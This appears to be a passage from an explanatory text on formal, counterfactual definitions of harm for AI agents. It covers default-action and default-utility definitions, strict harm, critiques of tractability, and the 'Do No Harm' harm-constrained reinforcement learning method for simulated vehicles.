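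| What the doctor does | Default: no drug | Default: drug | *d* = 0.6 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives the drug to an allergic patient | 0.4 | 0 | harm | harm |
| withholds it from a patient it would have cured | 0 | 0.4 | no harm | harm |
| withholds it from an allergic patient | 0 | 0 | no harm | no harm |

Under the default-action definition, changing the default changes which of the doctor's two mistakes counts as harm. With a default utility of 1, the doctor can cause harm by making either mistake, though the doctor isn't to blame for the reaction if nobody could have known about the allergy. The second row repeats the case of the plant that nobody watered, with the default utility in place of the neighbour's promise. Withholding a cure is harm if patients are entitled to one, but not if they are entitled only to be left no worse off.

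The same definition also distinguishes the bomb from the box. If full health is the default, staying beside the bomb harms the agent, while the resting box harms nobody because it affects nobody's utility. Like the blame formula, the definition works only because someone has already decided which outcomes are bad.

Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters normally get tips and depend on them, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip. As with the forest fire and the antidote, the equations are the same in both cases and only the default differs.

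The result also depends on which facts are held fixed. In another example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and swerves into a safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him more severely. With "uninjured" as the default, swerving still counts as harming Bob under the definition. This is because the test holds fixed the fact that the car didn't hit the stationary one, so if it hadn't swerved, Bob would have been uninjured. Holding facts fixed deals with backup causes, such as the second robot arm that could have pushed the box alone, but here it compares Bob's injury with an escape that wasn't available.

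They therefore add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, it didn't strictly harm Bob. Bob replies that it could have alerted him, and that he would have steered to safety. If he is right and the list of actions includes alerting him, swerving was strict harm. So Bob and the manufacturer can disagree about whether the car strictly harmed him even if they agree about the default.

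Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful. They also argue that it is too hard to compute except in simple models with few variables, and that it couldn't handle the drug example, where doses vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues concede that the problem is intractable in general, but expect practical cases to need only small models. Small models may be enough in court, where people argue about one accident at a time, but an agent that has to calculate harm at every step needs a faster method.

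### Training with a harm constraint

When Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) used harm to train simulated vehicles in *Do No Harm*, they chose a default action because it was more practical than a default utility, which would have required working out what was achievable from each state. Safe reinforcement learning often penalises an agent for breaking a constraint, for example by leaving the road. But a vehicle already sliding on ice may leave the road whatever it does, and an ever-growing penalty for a violation it can't avoid disrupts learning. *Do No Harm* therefore penalises only violations that are worse than those of a safe default policy, such as braking.

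A counterfactual measure of harm compares a learned driving policy with a default one under the same road conditions, because averages can hide harm. Suppose dry and icy roads are equally likely, and the default policy leaves the road by 1 metre on both. A learned policy that stays on the dry road but leaves the icy one by 2 metres has the same average. Compared with the default, its harm is 0 on the dry road and 1 on the icy one, or 0.5 on average, so a constraint on harm would reject it but a constraint on the average distance would not.

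Vaskov and colleagues tested the method on a rover driving on surfaces with uncertain friction and on a tractor-trailer that had to park. They report that it produced safer policies than existing constrained methods. They could replay the same conditions with the default policy because the friction was known in simulation, but a real vehicle would have to estimate it from how the vehicle moved. The default policies were also hand-made and imperfect, and the method doesn't count damage as harm if the default policy would have caused it too.

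None of these experiments on AUP, relative reachability or counterfactual harm used an agent built on a language model. For an agent that manages a company's customer records, sending no command is a natural null action, and a program can easily list the records that changed. But a measure of harm requires predicting what would have happened to the customers if the agent had left their records alone, which is much harder.
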